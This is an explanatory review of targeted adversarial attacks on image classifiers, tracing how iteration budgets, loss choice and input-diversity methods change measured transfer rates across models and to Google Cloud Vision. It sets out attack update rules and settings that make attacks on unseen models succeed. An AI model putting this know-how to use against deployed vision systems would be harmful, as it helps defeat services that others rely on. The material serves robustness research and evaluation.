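# Iteration budgets and the measured transferability of targeted adversarial attacks

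## What does it mean for a targeted attack to transfer, and how is it measured?

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a machine learning model gets it wrong. In image classification, the input is a photograph, the model is a neural network that picks one label from a fixed list, and the alteration is usually too faint for a person to notice. Many of these images also fool networks other than the one the attacker used to make them, a property researchers call transferability. It matters for security because an attacker can prepare an image on a network they own and use it against one they cannot inspect.

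The surrogate model is the network the attacker owns. The attacker knows its architecture and weights and optimises the altered image on it. The victim model is the network under attack, and it receives only the finished image. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than a hundred such attacks, all of which prepare the image without any contact with the victim model.

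A targeted attack succeeds only if the victim model gives the specific wrong label that the attacker chose beforehand, called the target class, whereas an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label. The labels usually come from ImageNet, a large photograph collection with 1,000 classes, many of them similar. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, pointed out that an untargeted attack on such a set of classes can produce an uninteresting mistake, such as confusing one breed of sled dog with another. They therefore also targeted the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability for the image, so that a dog would be labelled as something like an airplane.

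Making a classifier predict one chosen class out of 999 wrong ones is much harder than making it predict any of them. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and colleagues, 2018) describes a contest that Google Brain organised for the NIPS 2017 machine learning conference, in which attack programs were tested against unknown defences. On a scale where 1 means success on every image against every defence, the best untargeted entry scored 0.78 and the best targeted entry 0.40. The targeted score probably overstates transfer, because the winning team had observed no targeted transfer in its own trials and so optimised directly against several widely used models. Some of the defences presumably relied on those same models.

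These attacks alter an image in small steps. The iteration budget is the number of steps an evaluation allows per image, and the measured success of targeted attacks depends heavily on it.

### The basic iterative attack

The attacker works within a perturbation bound, written ε, which is the largest change allowed to any single pixel value on the 0 to 255 scale of ordinary image files. Kurakin and colleagues kept ε to 16 or less in most of their experiments, reasoning that people see such changes as slight noise, if they notice them at all. An ε of 16 has since become the common setting, which some papers write as 16/255.

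The same paper introduced the basic iterative method, now better known as I-FGSM (iterative fast gradient sign method). Let x be the original image, t the target class and J a loss that is small when the surrogate model favours t. J is commonly the cross-entropy loss, the negative logarithm of the probability of the target class; the logit loss, which uses the raw score for that class, is an alternative. The targeted version of the attack is

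$$x_0 = x, \qquad x_{i+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\{\,x_i - \alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x_i,t))\,\}$$

Each iteration runs the current image forward through the surrogate model to compute the loss, then uses a backward pass to compute the gradient. One forward and backward pass of one input through one model is a gradient evaluation. The sign of each gradient entry gives the direction in which a small change to that pixel value would raise the loss. The attack ignores the entry's size and moves the pixel value by the step size α in the opposite direction, to lower the loss. The clip operation then returns any value outside the range from x − ε to x + ε, or outside the valid range from 0 to 255, to the nearest limit. An untargeted attack differs only in that it uses the true label and adds the step instead of subtracting it.

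With a bound of 16 and a step of 2, a pixel value that starts at 100 must stay between 84 and 116. If the gradient keeps the same positive or negative sign, the value rises by 2 at each step and reaches 116 after eight steps. The ninth step would take it to 118, but clipping returns it to 116. If the sign flips at the twentieth step, the value drops to 114. Even over 300 iterations, the pixel can take only 17 values, which are the even offsets from −16 to +16 around its starting value.

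So after the eighth iteration, the largest change in the image cannot grow. Some pixel values whose gradients flipped early on will still be moving towards the bound, and the average change may rise for a while. But the later iterations mostly rearrange the perturbation, settling which of the 268,203 values in a 299 × 299 colour image end up high and which end up low. A longer run therefore extends the search among perturbations without raising the limit on their size.

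### What MI, TI and DI change

Plain I-FGSM nearly always fools the surrogate model but often fails on other models. The standard explanation is that the attack overfits to the surrogate, exploiting peculiarities that the victim model does not share. Three additions are meant to counter this overfitting, and most later targeted attacks use some or all of them.

MI adds momentum. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2017), in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*, replaced the current gradient with a running total of the gradients so far:

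$$g_{i+1} = \mu\, g_i + \frac{\nabla_x J(x_i,t)}{\lVert\nabla_x J(x_i,t)\rVert_1}, \qquad x_{i+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\{\,x_i - \alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}(g_{i+1})\,\}$$

The total starts at zero. Gradients vary a good deal in magnitude between iterations, so the division puts them on the same scale before they are added to the total. The decay factor μ sets how much weight earlier gradients keep. At the usual value of 1, the attack adds up all previous gradients, and at 0 it becomes I-FGSM. In the reported measurements, successive updates pointed in more similar directions with momentum than without.

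TI smooths the gradient. Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019), in *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, wanted a perturbation that works on the image and on slightly shifted copies of it. Done literally, with shifts of up to 10 pixels each way, this would take 441 gradient evaluations per iteration. They assumed that a convolutional network responds almost identically to an image and to a slightly shifted copy. On that assumption the gradient at the unshifted image can stand in for all the others, and averaging its shifted versions amounts to convolving it once with a fixed kernel W, a small grid of weights:

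$$x_{i+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\{\,x_i - \alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}(W * \nabla_x J(x_i,t))\,\}$$

The computation drops back to one gradient evaluation. The method was designed to attack defended models, which base their decisions on different image regions from ordinary models. Later work has favoured smaller kernels when the victim model has no defence.

DI randomises the input. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Transferability of Adversarial Examples with Input Diversity*, passed the image through a random transformation D before computing the gradient:

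$$x_{i+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\epsilon}\{\,x_i - \alpha\cdot\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(D(x_i;p),t))\,\}$$

With probability p = 0.5, D enlarges a 299-pixel image to a random size below 330 and pads it with zeros to 330 at a random position. Otherwise it leaves the image unchanged. The transformation is differentiable, so the gradient is still taken with respect to the original pixels. The resizing and padding change from one iteration to the next, unlike the TI kernel, which stays fixed. *The Scissors Effect* (2026) reports that DI's benefit breaks down when the surrogate model is robust to adversarial examples, and attributes most of the harm to the resizing.

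Untargeted results from Xie and colleagues show that adding MI and DI to I-FGSM improves transfer. They optimised images on Inception-v3, a standard image classifier, and tested them on the related Inception-v4. I-FGSM fooled the surrogate model, Inception-v3, on 99.9% of images, whether used alone, with MI, with DI or with both. On the victim model, Inception-v4, the success rate was 14.8% for I-FGSM alone, 36.6% with MI, 35.5% with DI and 63.9% with both. Transfer rates therefore differed by up to a factor of four among attacks whose success on the surrogate was equal and already near its maximum.

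An attack can also combine the additions in one iteration, which transforms the image, takes the gradient, smooths it, adds it to the running total and steps by the sign of that total. This requires only one gradient evaluation per surrogate model.

### When the budget sets the step

There are two ways of keeping the image inside the bound. One is to fix α and clip, as above. The other, which Dong and colleagues wrote into their momentum algorithm, is to set

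$$\alpha = \epsilon / T$$

where T is the iteration budget. T steps of this size add up to exactly ε, so the image cannot leave the bound even without clipping.

The second convention sets the step size to the bound divided by the number of iterations. With a bound of 16, the step is 1.6 for 10 iterations, 0.8 for 20, and about 0.05 for 300. A pixel value then reaches the edge of the bound only if all its steps go in the same direction, and a single reversal leaves it two steps short. With a fixed step of 2, each pixel value can move a total of 600 over 300 iterations, so it can reverse many times and still finish at the edge.

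Raising the budget under the coupled rule also changes the step, so an experimenter cannot tell from the result alone which change mattered. The coupled rule requires a separate run for each budget, because the tenth image of a 300-iteration run has moved by at most half a unit and has little to do with the output of a 10-iteration run. With a fixed step, one long run includes the result of every shorter run, apart from differences caused by the random draws in DI.

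Recent targeted evaluations mostly fix the step size. Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *On Success and Simplicity*, used a step of 2 for 300 iterations. Wang and colleagues use a step of 1.6 for both untargeted attacks, which run for 10 iterations, and targeted attacks, which run for 300, although 1.6 is the coupled value for a budget of 10. Zhao and colleagues also varied the step size and found that targeted transfer changed little, improving slightly with larger steps. This gives some reassurance when comparing papers that fix the step at different values, but less when one of them shrinks it in proportion to the budget.

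The bound ε restricts the image that the victim model receives, while the iteration budget T restricts only how much the attacker computes. An image from iteration 300 obeys the same bound as one from iteration 10. Anyone with the original and perturbed images can check the bound, and the organisers of the 2017 competition enforced it by projecting every submitted image back inside it before the defences ran. A larger ε makes the attack easier but the change more visible. A larger T takes the attacker more time, about three seconds per image for 300 iterations on the graphics card that Zhao and colleagues used. They doubt that a practical attacker would face an iteration limit at all.

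### The transfer rate and the transfer curve

The targeted transfer rate is the share of altered images to which the victim model assigns the target class. For n images, with $x_T^{(k)}$ the k-th image after T iterations, $t_k$ its target class and $f_v$ the victim model,

$$R(T) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[f_v(x_T^{(k)}) = t_k\big]$$

The bracket equals 1 when the labels match and 0 otherwise. An image that the victim model assigns to a third class does not count as a success, although it would in an untargeted evaluation. The rate applies to one pairing of surrogate and victim model. The competition score used the same count, averaged over all the defences.

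Papers differ in which images they include when they calculate the transfer rate. Gu, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks*, define a fooling rate that counts only images that already fool the surrogate model. The choice matters most at small iteration budgets. Suppose, with invented figures, that after a few iterations 400 of 1,000 images fool the surrogate model and 40 of those also fool the victim model, while after 300 iterations the counts are 1,000 and 400. Dividing by all images gives a rise from 4% to 40%. Dividing by the images that fool the surrogate model gives a rise from 10% to 40%, which leaves out part of what the extra iterations achieved.

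Plotting R(T) against T gives the transfer curve. The horizontal axis can instead count gradient evaluations, which differ from iterations when each iteration uses more than one. For example, an attack that optimises on four surrogate models at once needs at least four gradient evaluations per iteration. The curve has reached a plateau when further iterations no longer change the rate by more than noise. With 1,000 test images, a rate near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points. A paper that reports a single rate gives only one point on the curve, so the reader cannot tell whether the rate was still rising.

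### The usual test images

Most of these evaluations use the same 1,000 images, known as the ImageNet-compatible dataset, which were the development set of the 2017 competition. The organisers wanted images that no public dataset had contained, so that entrants could not have tuned their programs to them. According to the competition report by Kurakin and colleagues, the organisers collected new photographs, labelled them with a pretrained ImageNet classifier and then checked the labels by hand. They gave entrants the 1,000 images at the start and kept another 5,000 secret for the final scoring. Each of the 1,000 images is 299 × 299 pixels and has a true label and an assigned target class, though some evaluations, including that of Wang and colleagues, shrink the images to 224 × 224.

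The set is convenient for targeted work because its targets are assigned, and the difficulty of a targeted attack depends a good deal on the target. One of Zhao and colleagues' attacks succeeded on 83.8% of images when the target was the class ranked second in the prediction for the original image, but on 52.8% when it was the class ranked last. Authors free to choose their own targets could therefore shift the success rate by tens of percentage points without changing the attack.

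*SCOOTER* (2025), which proposes a way of evaluating adversarial images with human judges, rejects the set partly because some pictures carry watermarks or look edited. Its other objection is that a victim model should easily classify the unaltered images correctly, since otherwise mistakes the model would make anyway count as successes for the attack. This problem should affect targeted rates less, because an image the model already misclassifies counts only if the wrong label happens to be the assigned one. It does affect untargeted rates, and Xie and colleagues avoided it by testing on 5,000 ImageNet images that all their networks classified correctly.

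## Why did evaluations stop at ten or twenty iterations?

The habit came from untargeted research, where ten iterations seemed to be enough, and two competitions reinforced it by limiting computing time. Researchers then carried it over to targeted attacks, mostly without checking whether the transfer rate was still rising. The experiments date from 2016 to 2021, so their low targeted transfer rates are weak evidence of what attacks can achieve now.

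Short iteration budgets go back to the original iterative attack. In 2016 Kurakin and colleagues set the number of iterations to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which gives 5 iterations when the bound ε is 4, 10 when it is 8 and 20 when it is 16. They chose this rule heuristically, for reasons unrelated to transfer. It allowed enough steps for the image to reach the edge of the bound and kept the amount of computation manageable.

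### The momentum paper's test of one to ten iterations

The main evidence for ten iterations came from the 2017 paper by Dong and colleagues that introduced the momentum attack. They optimised untargeted images on Inception-v3 with a bound of 16, varied the number of iterations from 1 to 10, and tested the results on three unseen models. As they added iterations, plain I-FGSM's success rate on the unseen models gradually fell, while the momentum version's stayed high. On the surrogate model, the two attacks did equally well.

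In their main results, a single step of the full 16 units, equivalent to I-FGSM with one iteration, fooled Inception-v3 on 72.3% of images and the unseen Inception-v4 on 28.2%. Ten iterations of I-FGSM raised the rate on Inception-v3 to 100% but lowered it on Inception-v4 to 22.8%. Ten iterations with momentum also fooled Inception-v3 on every image, and raised the rate on Inception-v4 to 48.8%.

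Dong and colleagues took the decline as proof of overfitting to the surrogate, and they thought momentum helps to prevent it. On that view, extra iterations would harm the plain attack. They would also do little for the momentum attack, which already fooled the surrogate on nearly every image. Ten iterations therefore looked like a sensible budget for untargeted attacks, and Wang and colleagues still use it.

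Sangxia Huang, who came second in both attack tracks of the NIPS 2017 contest, also noticed that untargeted attacks on undefended networks typically succeeded within three or four rounds, according to the competition report by Kurakin and colleagues. Attacks on adversarially trained networks, which are trained on adversarial examples to resist them, took longer.

The momentum paper's test was weaker evidence than it looked, even for untargeted attacks. It stopped at ten iterations, so it could not show what happens at 100. It also probably reduced the step size as the budget grew, as the published algorithm does. If so, I-FGSM made a smaller average change in ten iterations than in one. Dong and colleagues suggested that momentum may help partly by making the overall perturbation larger. Some of I-FGSM's decline may therefore come from smaller perturbations rather than overfitting.

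The test gave no direct evidence about targeted attacks. Dong and colleagues wrote that their findings applied across attack settings, but they ran their targeted attacks on unseen models at only one budget, 20 iterations.

### Time limits in two competitions

The NIPS 2017 competition gave each program 500 seconds to process a batch of 100 images. Kurakin and colleagues say they set the limit to contain the cost of running the contest, which had 91 untargeted attacks, 65 targeted attacks and 107 defences in its final round. If a program ran over, the organisers interrupted it and moved on to the next batch, and the unfinished images scored nothing. The top five targeted entries used most of the time available, with median times of 392 to 495 seconds per batch. The organisers' own baseline, a plain targeted attack with 20 iterations, took 127 seconds.

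The limit was tightest for attacks on several surrogate models at once, because each model adds a gradient evaluation to every iteration. The winning targeted entry ran 40 iterations on two models (80 gradient evaluations per image) when the perturbation bound was below 8, and 20 iterations on five models (100 evaluations) for larger bounds. The same team's untargeted entry ran 10 iterations on eight models (80 evaluations). So the budgets of 10, 20 and 40 iterations mostly reflected how many models the team wanted to include.

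A successor contest, CAAD 2018, doubled the largest permitted bound to 32 but cut the time limit from five seconds per image to one (1,000 seconds for 1,000 images), though on a faster graphics card. Sharma, Le and Alzantot (2018), who won both attack tracks, report in *CAAD 2018* that the 2017 winners' targeted attack could run for at most 20 iterations under the old limit and 10 under the new one.

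The time limits also affected what entrants concluded about targeted attacks. The team that came third in the 2017 targeted track ran ten-iteration attacks on single models and found that other models almost never classified the resulting images as the target class. Huang tried the random image augmentation used in the untargeted entry and found that it severely reduced targeted success, even on the surrogate models. The augmented attacks usually produced a wrong label other than the target, so Huang left augmentation out of the targeted entry.

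### The 2018 experiments with longer runs

Sharma and colleagues first tested targeted attacks without regard to the time limit. They started from the 2017 winners' momentum attack, which optimised on Inception-v3 and four adversarially trained networks. They then made a version that randomly resized and padded the image at every iteration, much as DI does. In separate tests limited to ten iterations, they also smoothed the gradient with a Gaussian filter, much as TI does. All tests used the 1,000 development images from the 2017 contest, presumably with the new contest's bound of 32.

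The table gives the percentage of images that each model or defence assigned to the target class.

| Attack | Iterations | Inception-v3 | Adversarially trained Inception-ResNet-v2 | NASNet | Denoising defence | Random resizing defence | Dropout defence |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Momentum | 10 | 99.7 | 87.4 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Momentum | 1,000 | 100 | 96.4 | 0.52 | 0 | 0.84 | 0 |
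| Momentum + random preprocessing | 10 | 73.5 | 17.9 | 0.86 | 0.05 | 17.6 | 0 |
| Momentum + random preprocessing | 100 | 97.4 | 47.8 | 42.5 | 16.2 | 46.4 | 4.13 |
| Momentum + random preprocessing | 500 | 100 | 82.2 | 50.3 | 43.8 | 82.9 | 11.5 |
| Momentum + random preprocessing | 1,000 | 100 | 91.7 | 71.5 | 68.9 | 90.5 | 22.0 |
| Momentum + smoothing | 10 | 99.8 | 82.4 | 29.6 | 62.9 | 45.3 | 0 |
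| Momentum + smoothing + random preprocessing | 10 | 98.1 | 72.7 | 45.9 | 62.0 | 58.4 | 0.10 |

Inception-v3 and the adversarially trained Inception-ResNet-v2 were among the surrogate models, so their columns show whether the optimisation succeeded, not whether the attack transferred. NASNet is the cleanest test of transfer because it was undefended and was not used in the optimisation. The random resizing defence added random preprocessing to one of the surrogate models, so Sharma and colleagues did not count success against it as transfer when the attack used the same preprocessing.

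On NASNet, the momentum attack almost never produced the target class, even after 1,000 iterations. With random preprocessing, the success rate was 0.86% after 10 iterations, 42.5% after 100 and 71.5% after 1,000, so the experiment did not find a plateau. After 10 iterations, the randomised attack did not yet fully fool even its surrogate models. It produced the target class on only 17.9% of images for the adversarially trained surrogate.

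A test therefore had to combine long runs with random preprocessing to reveal the effect. A researcher who ran only the momentum attack for longer would have concluded that the iteration budget hardly mattered. If they had instead added random preprocessing but kept to ten iterations, they would have concluded that the preprocessing was useless, or harmful, as Huang had found with a related form of augmentation.

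Sharma and colleagues could not use this discovery in the contest, because 100 iterations was ten times the limit. They turned to gradient smoothing instead, which reached 29.6% on NASNet in ten iterations, or 45.9% with random preprocessing. They called this effectiveness surprising and not well understood. The results also show that some targeted transfer was possible in ten iterations, at least with five surrogate models and a large bound. Their final entry combined smoothing with random preprocessing, and applied the preprocessing on only half of the iterations to preserve success on the surrogate models. They did not report longer runs with smoothing, so the table does not show how much smoothing would have gained from more iterations.

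### How targeted research kept the short budgets

The belief that targeted attacks hardly transfer is older than the ten-iteration habit. In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) studied 100 images that five ImageNet models all classified correctly. They chose target classes by hand that were far in meaning from the true labels. They concluded that targeted images made with existing approaches "almost never transfer with their target labels". When they optimised images on several models at once, a large proportion transferred.

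Short runs cannot fully explain why targeted attacks generated on single models failed to transfer. The untargeted version of the optimisation attack ran for 100 iterations, by which point its loss had converged. If the targeted version ran for as long, it had far more steps than most later attacks. But it did not randomise the input, and neither did the momentum attack that Sharma and colleagues ran unsuccessfully for 1,000 iterations.

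The claim became stronger as others repeated it. Dong and colleagues cited Liu and colleagues for the statement that fooling an unseen model in this way is "impossible" when the attacker uses only one surrogate model and the dataset has as many classes as ImageNet. They therefore optimised their own targeted attacks on six models together. They also raised the bound to 48, three times the usual value. After 20 iterations, the momentum attack reached the target class on at least 99.5% of images for the surrogate ensemble, 11.4% to 17.6% for unseen models with ordinary training, and less than 1% for unseen models with adversarial training.

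Looking back, Zhao and colleagues described budgets of 20 iterations or fewer as typical of targeted research and cited four papers as examples. They found the practice somewhat understandable, given that untargeted research had done the same. The settings of individual papers and contest entries largely bear them out:

| Work | Targeted attack | Iterations |
|---|---|---:|
| Dong and colleagues | Momentum attack on six models | 20 |
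| Kurakin and colleagues | Contest winners, on two or five models | 40 or 20 |
| Kurakin and colleagues | Third-placed team's tests on single models | 10 |
| Sharma and colleagues | Tests within the CAAD 2018 time limit | 10 |
| Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues (2020), in *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* | All attacks, including baselines | 10 |

The only budget above 20 is the winners' 40 iterations, which they used for small bounds and only two models. Contest rules explain the low iteration counts in some rows, but Inkawhich and colleagues had no contest deadline. They used the bound of 16 and set the step to a tenth of it. At these settings, the momentum attack produced the target class on 1.3% to 2.9% of images, depending on the pair of models. A plain iterative attack with a random starting point did so on 0.3% to 0.6%. Neither baseline randomised the input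 at each step.

Inkawhich and colleagues cited the CAAD 2018 paper to support the view that targeted attacks are harder. That is a fair reading, but the paper also reported large gains from random preprocessing and longer runs.

### Training models for each target class

Simple attacks appeared to succeed only a few percent of the time, so methods that needed more computation seemed worth trying. Inkawhich and colleagues proposed the Feature Distribution Attack (FDA), which trains small additional classifiers on the surrogate model's internal features, each to detect one class at one layer. To make an adversarial image, the attacker feeds the image's features at a chosen layer to the target class's classifier and alters the image until the classifier classifies them as that class. Inkawhich and colleagues reasoned that features from the middle of a network are less specific to that network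 than its final output, so perturbations based on them should transfer better.

FDA needs an extra classifier for each class at each layer, so one surrogate model, DenseNet-121, needed 140 classifiers for 14 layers and ten classes. Covering all 1,000 classes at every layer would have taken too much computation, so the researchers covered them at only one layer in each of two surrogate models. There, the best version of FDA reached rates of 15.9% to 30.9%, roughly ten times those of the momentum baseline.

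In *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations*, Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2021) trained a separate generator for each target class, a network that produces the perturbation for an image in one forward pass, without optimising each image separately. Training each generator took 20 passes through 50,000 ImageNet photographs, along with 1,300 photographs of the target class.

Naseer and colleagues blamed the poor targeted transfer of earlier attacks on their reliance on class boundaries, which differ between models. In their tests, the momentum attack reached success rates of 0.4% to 3.4% on unseen models, and an attack using DI reached 1.0% to 15.5%. They ran these attacks with the original researchers' default settings or code. Since those researchers had worked mainly on untargeted attacks, the low rates may be due as much to short runs as to class boundaries.

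Zhao and colleagues, who later challenged this view of simple attacks, say that researchers turned to trained models because of a "broad consensus" that targeted transfer was extremely difficult. That was probably not the only motive, since Inkawhich and colleagues also wanted to explain how networks represent classes. But the weak baselines made the additional training look necessary. Inkawhich and colleagues gave every attack ten iterations, which was equal treatment in that respect but left open whether the simple attacks would have caught up with more iterations.

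## How much does the transfer rate rise when targeted attacks run for hundreds of iterations?

Running simple attacks for 300 iterations instead of 20 more than doubled their transfer rate on some pairs of models but barely raised it on others. The main evidence comes from Zhao and colleagues, who ran existing attacks for longer and recorded the transfer rate after 20, 100 and 300 iterations.

The experiments used the ImageNet-compatible images and their assigned targets, with a perturbation bound of 16 and a step size of 2. Every attack in the main comparison combined MI, TI and DI. Each of four classifiers with different designs (ResNet50, DenseNet121, VGG16 and Inception-v3) served as the surrogate model, with the other three as victim models, for a total of 12 surrogate-victim pairs.

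The three attacks differed only in their loss, which was cross-entropy, the logit loss or Po+Trip. Po+Trip came from earlier work on targeted transfer. It uses a distance measure that makes the gradient grow during the run, and adds a term that pushes the image away from its original class.

The table shows eight of the 12 pairs. Each cell gives the targeted transfer rate, in percent, after 20, 100 and 300 iterations.

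| Surrogate model | Victim model | Cross-entropy | Po+Trip | Logit |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| ResNet50 | DenseNet121 | 26.9 / 39.4 / 42.6 | 26.7 / 53.0 / 54.7 | 29.3 / 63.3 / 72.5 |
| ResNet50 | VGG16 | 17.3 / 27.3 / 30.4 | 18.8 / 34.2 / 34.4 | 24.0 / 55.7 / 62.7 |
| ResNet50 | Inception-v3 | 2.4 / 3.8 / 4.1 | 2.9 / 6.0 / 5.9 | 3.0 / 7.2 / 9.4 |
| DenseNet121 | ResNet50 | 13.1 / 17.3 / 19.4 | 10.1 / 14.7 / 14.7 | 17.2 / 39.7 / 43.7 |
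| DenseNet121 | Inception-v3 | 1.9 / 3.3 / 3.5 | 2.1 / 3.0 / 2.7 | 2.7 / 6.9 / 7.6 |
| VGG16 | DenseNet121 | 0.5 / 0.3 / 0.1 | 0.6 / 0.6 / 0.7 | 3.6 / 11.7 / 13.2 |
| VGG16 | Inception-v3 | 0 / 0.1 / 0 | 0.2 / 0.1 / 0.1 | 0.2 / 0.7 / 0.9 |
| Inception-v3 | DenseNet121 | 0.8 / 2.5 / 2.9 | 0.8 / 3.1 / 3.3 | 1.2 / 2.8 / 5.3 |

Averaged over all 12 pairs, the transfer rate with the logit loss rose from about 8% at 20 iterations to 20% at 100 and 23% at 300. With cross-entropy, it rose from 6% to 9% and then 10%. Most of the improvement came in the first 100 iterations, and it was much larger with the logit loss.

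### From ResNet50 to DenseNet121

The pair with the highest rates shows how the loss and the iteration budget interact.

| Loss | 20 iterations | 300 iterations |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cross-entropy | 26.9 | 42.6 |
| Logit | 29.3 | 72.5 |

Start from cross-entropy at 20 iterations, the kind of setting that earlier targeted research used. Extending the run to 300 iterations adds 15.7 percentage points. Switching to the logit loss but staying at 20 iterations adds 2.4. If the two changes worked independently, making both would add 18.1 points and bring the rate to 45.0%. In fact it adds 45.6 points, so 27.5 points come from the combination:

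$$72.5 - 42.6 - 29.3 + 26.9 = 27.5$$

The benefit of a longer run therefore depends on the loss. Going from 20 to 300 iterations raises the transfer rate by 15.7 points with cross-entropy and by 43.2 with the logit loss. The logit loss leads cross-entropy by 2.4 points at 20 iterations and by 29.9 at 300. A researcher who tested it within the usual short budget would have seen 24 more successes in 1,000 images, and could easily have dismissed it as a minor improvement. Zhao and colleagues attribute the difference to the cross-entropy gradient, which shrinks towards zero as the surrogate model's probability for the target class approaches 1.

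With the logit loss, the rate on this pair rose by 34.0 points between 20 and 100 iterations and by another 9.2 between 100 and 300. The second gain is well beyond noise, since a rate near 70% on 1,000 images has a standard error of about 1.4 points. Zhao and colleagues chose 300 iterations to make sure that the attacks converged. The table supports convergence for Po+Trip, which gained only 1.7 points after iteration 100, but three readings cannot show whether the logit loss curve had levelled off by iteration 300 or was still rising.

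### Untargeted attacks level off early

Zhao and colleagues also plotted transfer curves up to 300 iterations for targeted and untargeted versions of the cross-entropy attack. The untargeted curves converged quickly, but the targeted ones took many more iterations to reach their highest rates.

The targeted and untargeted attacks use the same update rule, so the targeted transfer rate rises slowly because the task is harder, not because the method is generally slow. Ten iterations may have been enough for untargeted attacks, but that budget stopped targeted attacks long before they converged.

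### Long runs help mainly when the input changes at every step

The same plot shows the separate effects of MI, TI and DI. With cross-entropy, DI alone produced substantial targeted transfer over a long run. MI alone and TI alone made little difference to the plain attack's poor transfer rates, even with 300 iterations. The combination of all three did best.

Zhao and colleagues suggest that DI does better than TI because it transforms the image differently at each iteration. The attack then has to find a perturbation that moves the prediction towards the target class across many versions of the image, which makes overfitting to the surrogate less likely. MI steadies the update direction but, in their view, does not make it more accurate for the target class.

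This fits the older experiment by Sharma and colleagues, in which long runs of the momentum attack transferred only with random preprocessing. Liu, Peng and colleagues (2024) found a similar pattern in *S4ST*, where they ran targeted attacks from ResNet50 for 900 iterations and averaged the transfer rate over 14 victim models. MI and TI together reached 0.8%. Adding DI raised the average to 22.4%, while computing time rose only from 1.24 to 1.44 seconds per image.

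A longer run is therefore not enough by itself. Zhao and colleagues say that earlier attempts at simple targeted transfer had been limited to MI, which would explain why nobody saw a reason to continue past 20 iterations. Their claim is slightly too broad, since Naseer and colleagues had tested DI. In an earlier draft, Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that those results already favoured DI, though under limited iterations.

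### Could the step size explain the gain?

The 20-iteration attacks had enough steps to use the full bound, since a pixel value can reach the edge in eight steps of 2, which leaves 12 more for corrections.

Zhao and colleagues tested different step sizes with all three losses because earlier research had found that larger steps help untargeted attacks escape poor solutions. Changing the step size had little effect on targeted transfer, and the logit loss stayed ahead at every size, so its advantage does not depend on using a step size of 2.

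The draft describes this as a finding about attacks that have converged, so it is stronger evidence about long runs than about short ones. A larger step might have helped somewhat at 20 iterations. The finding also doesn't cover the older rule that shrinks the step as the iteration budget grows.

### Long runs against trained models

With longer runs, Zhao and colleagues could check whether targeted attacks really needed models trained for each target class.

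Zhao and colleagues compared the logit attack with the generators of Naseer and colleagues, using ResNet50 as the only known model and ten target classes. At a bound of 16, the generators did somewhat better, with 79.6% against 75.9% on DenseNet121 and 78.6% against 72.5% on VGG16. At a bound of 8, the logit attack did better on DenseNet121, with 44.5% against 37.5%, and the two were level on VGG16 at just under 47%. Zhao and colleagues think the generators rely on drawing recognisable patterns of the target class, which is harder to do within a tight bound.

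The comparison with the Feature Distribution Attack was less direct. Its code was not available, so the comparison used a test from its developers' later work, in which the image starts as random noise and may change without limit. Every attack ran for 200 iterations. From ResNet50 to DenseNet121, the transfer rate was 65.8% for an extended version of the Feature Distribution Attack, 69.3% for cross-entropy and 84.1% for the logit loss. On VGG16 the rates were 48.1%, 54.1% and 74.2%. Results on unbounded noise images are weak evidence about altering a real photograph, but because even cross-entropy beat a method that uses trained classifiers, they do count against the idea that targeted transfer requires a separate model for each class.

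### Where 300 iterations were not enough

Targeted attacks rarely transferred to Inception-v3, even after 300 iterations with the logit loss. The transfer rate was 9.4% from ResNet50, 7.6% from DenseNet121 and 0.9% from VGG16. Inception-v3 was also a poor surrogate model, and its highest transfer rate to any victim model was 5.3%.

VGG16 was also a poor surrogate. With cross-entropy, its transfer rate to DenseNet121 fell from 0.5% to 0.1% as the run grew longer, or from five images to one. With the logit loss, the rate rose from 3.6% to 13.2%, still far below the 72.5% that ResNet50 achieved on the same victim.

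Zhao and colleagues suggest that attacks may transfer better with ResNet50 and DenseNet121 because these models have skip connections, which carry signals past some layers and which earlier work had linked to better transfer. They suggest that the low rates on Inception-v3 may come from its unusually elaborate design, which has convolutions of several sizes side by side and two auxiliary classifiers. They did not test either explanation, and they left the low rates on Inception-v3 to future work.

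They also attacked Google Cloud Vision, a commercial image-labelling service. They optimised each image on all four models together for 300 iterations and sent the service 100 images whose originals it had labelled correctly. The logit attack obtained the target class for 18 of them, Po+Trip for 8 and cross-entropy for 7. The untargeted success rates for the same images were 51%, 44% and 51%, so removing the correct label was much easier than inserting the chosen one.

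Zhao and colleagues used a generous test for success, counting any image for which the target class appeared anywhere in the service's list of up to ten labels, each with a confidence of at least 50%. They also treated labels of similar meaning as equivalent, because the service does not use the ImageNet classes. With only 100 images, the 18% success rate has a statistical uncertainty range of roughly 11% to 27%. The experiment shows that some targeted transfer to a commercial system was possible in 2021, but it does not show how much the long run contributed, because they report the service's responses only for images from iteration 300.

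### Rates in later work

Two later papers reran the logit attack with MI, TI and DI to use as a baseline, on the same images and with the same perturbation bound and step size. *Improving Transferable Targeted Attacks with Feature Tuning Mixup* (Liang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) ran it from ResNet50 for 300 iterations. The transfer rates on DenseNet121, VGG16 and Inception-v3 were all within about two percentage points of the originals.

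In the other paper, *Everywhere Attack* (AAAI 2025), Zeng, Cui and colleagues stopped at 200 iterations, a budget that Zhao and colleagues had not tabulated. Their baseline rate falls between Zhao and colleagues' rates at 100 and 300 iterations for 11 of the 12 pairs, and equals the rate at 100 for the twelfth. From ResNet50 to DenseNet121, for example, the rates from the two papers are 29.3% at 20 iterations, 63.3% at 100, 70.0% at 200 and 72.5% at 300. The effect of the longer run is evidently reproducible, at least with this dataset and these settings.

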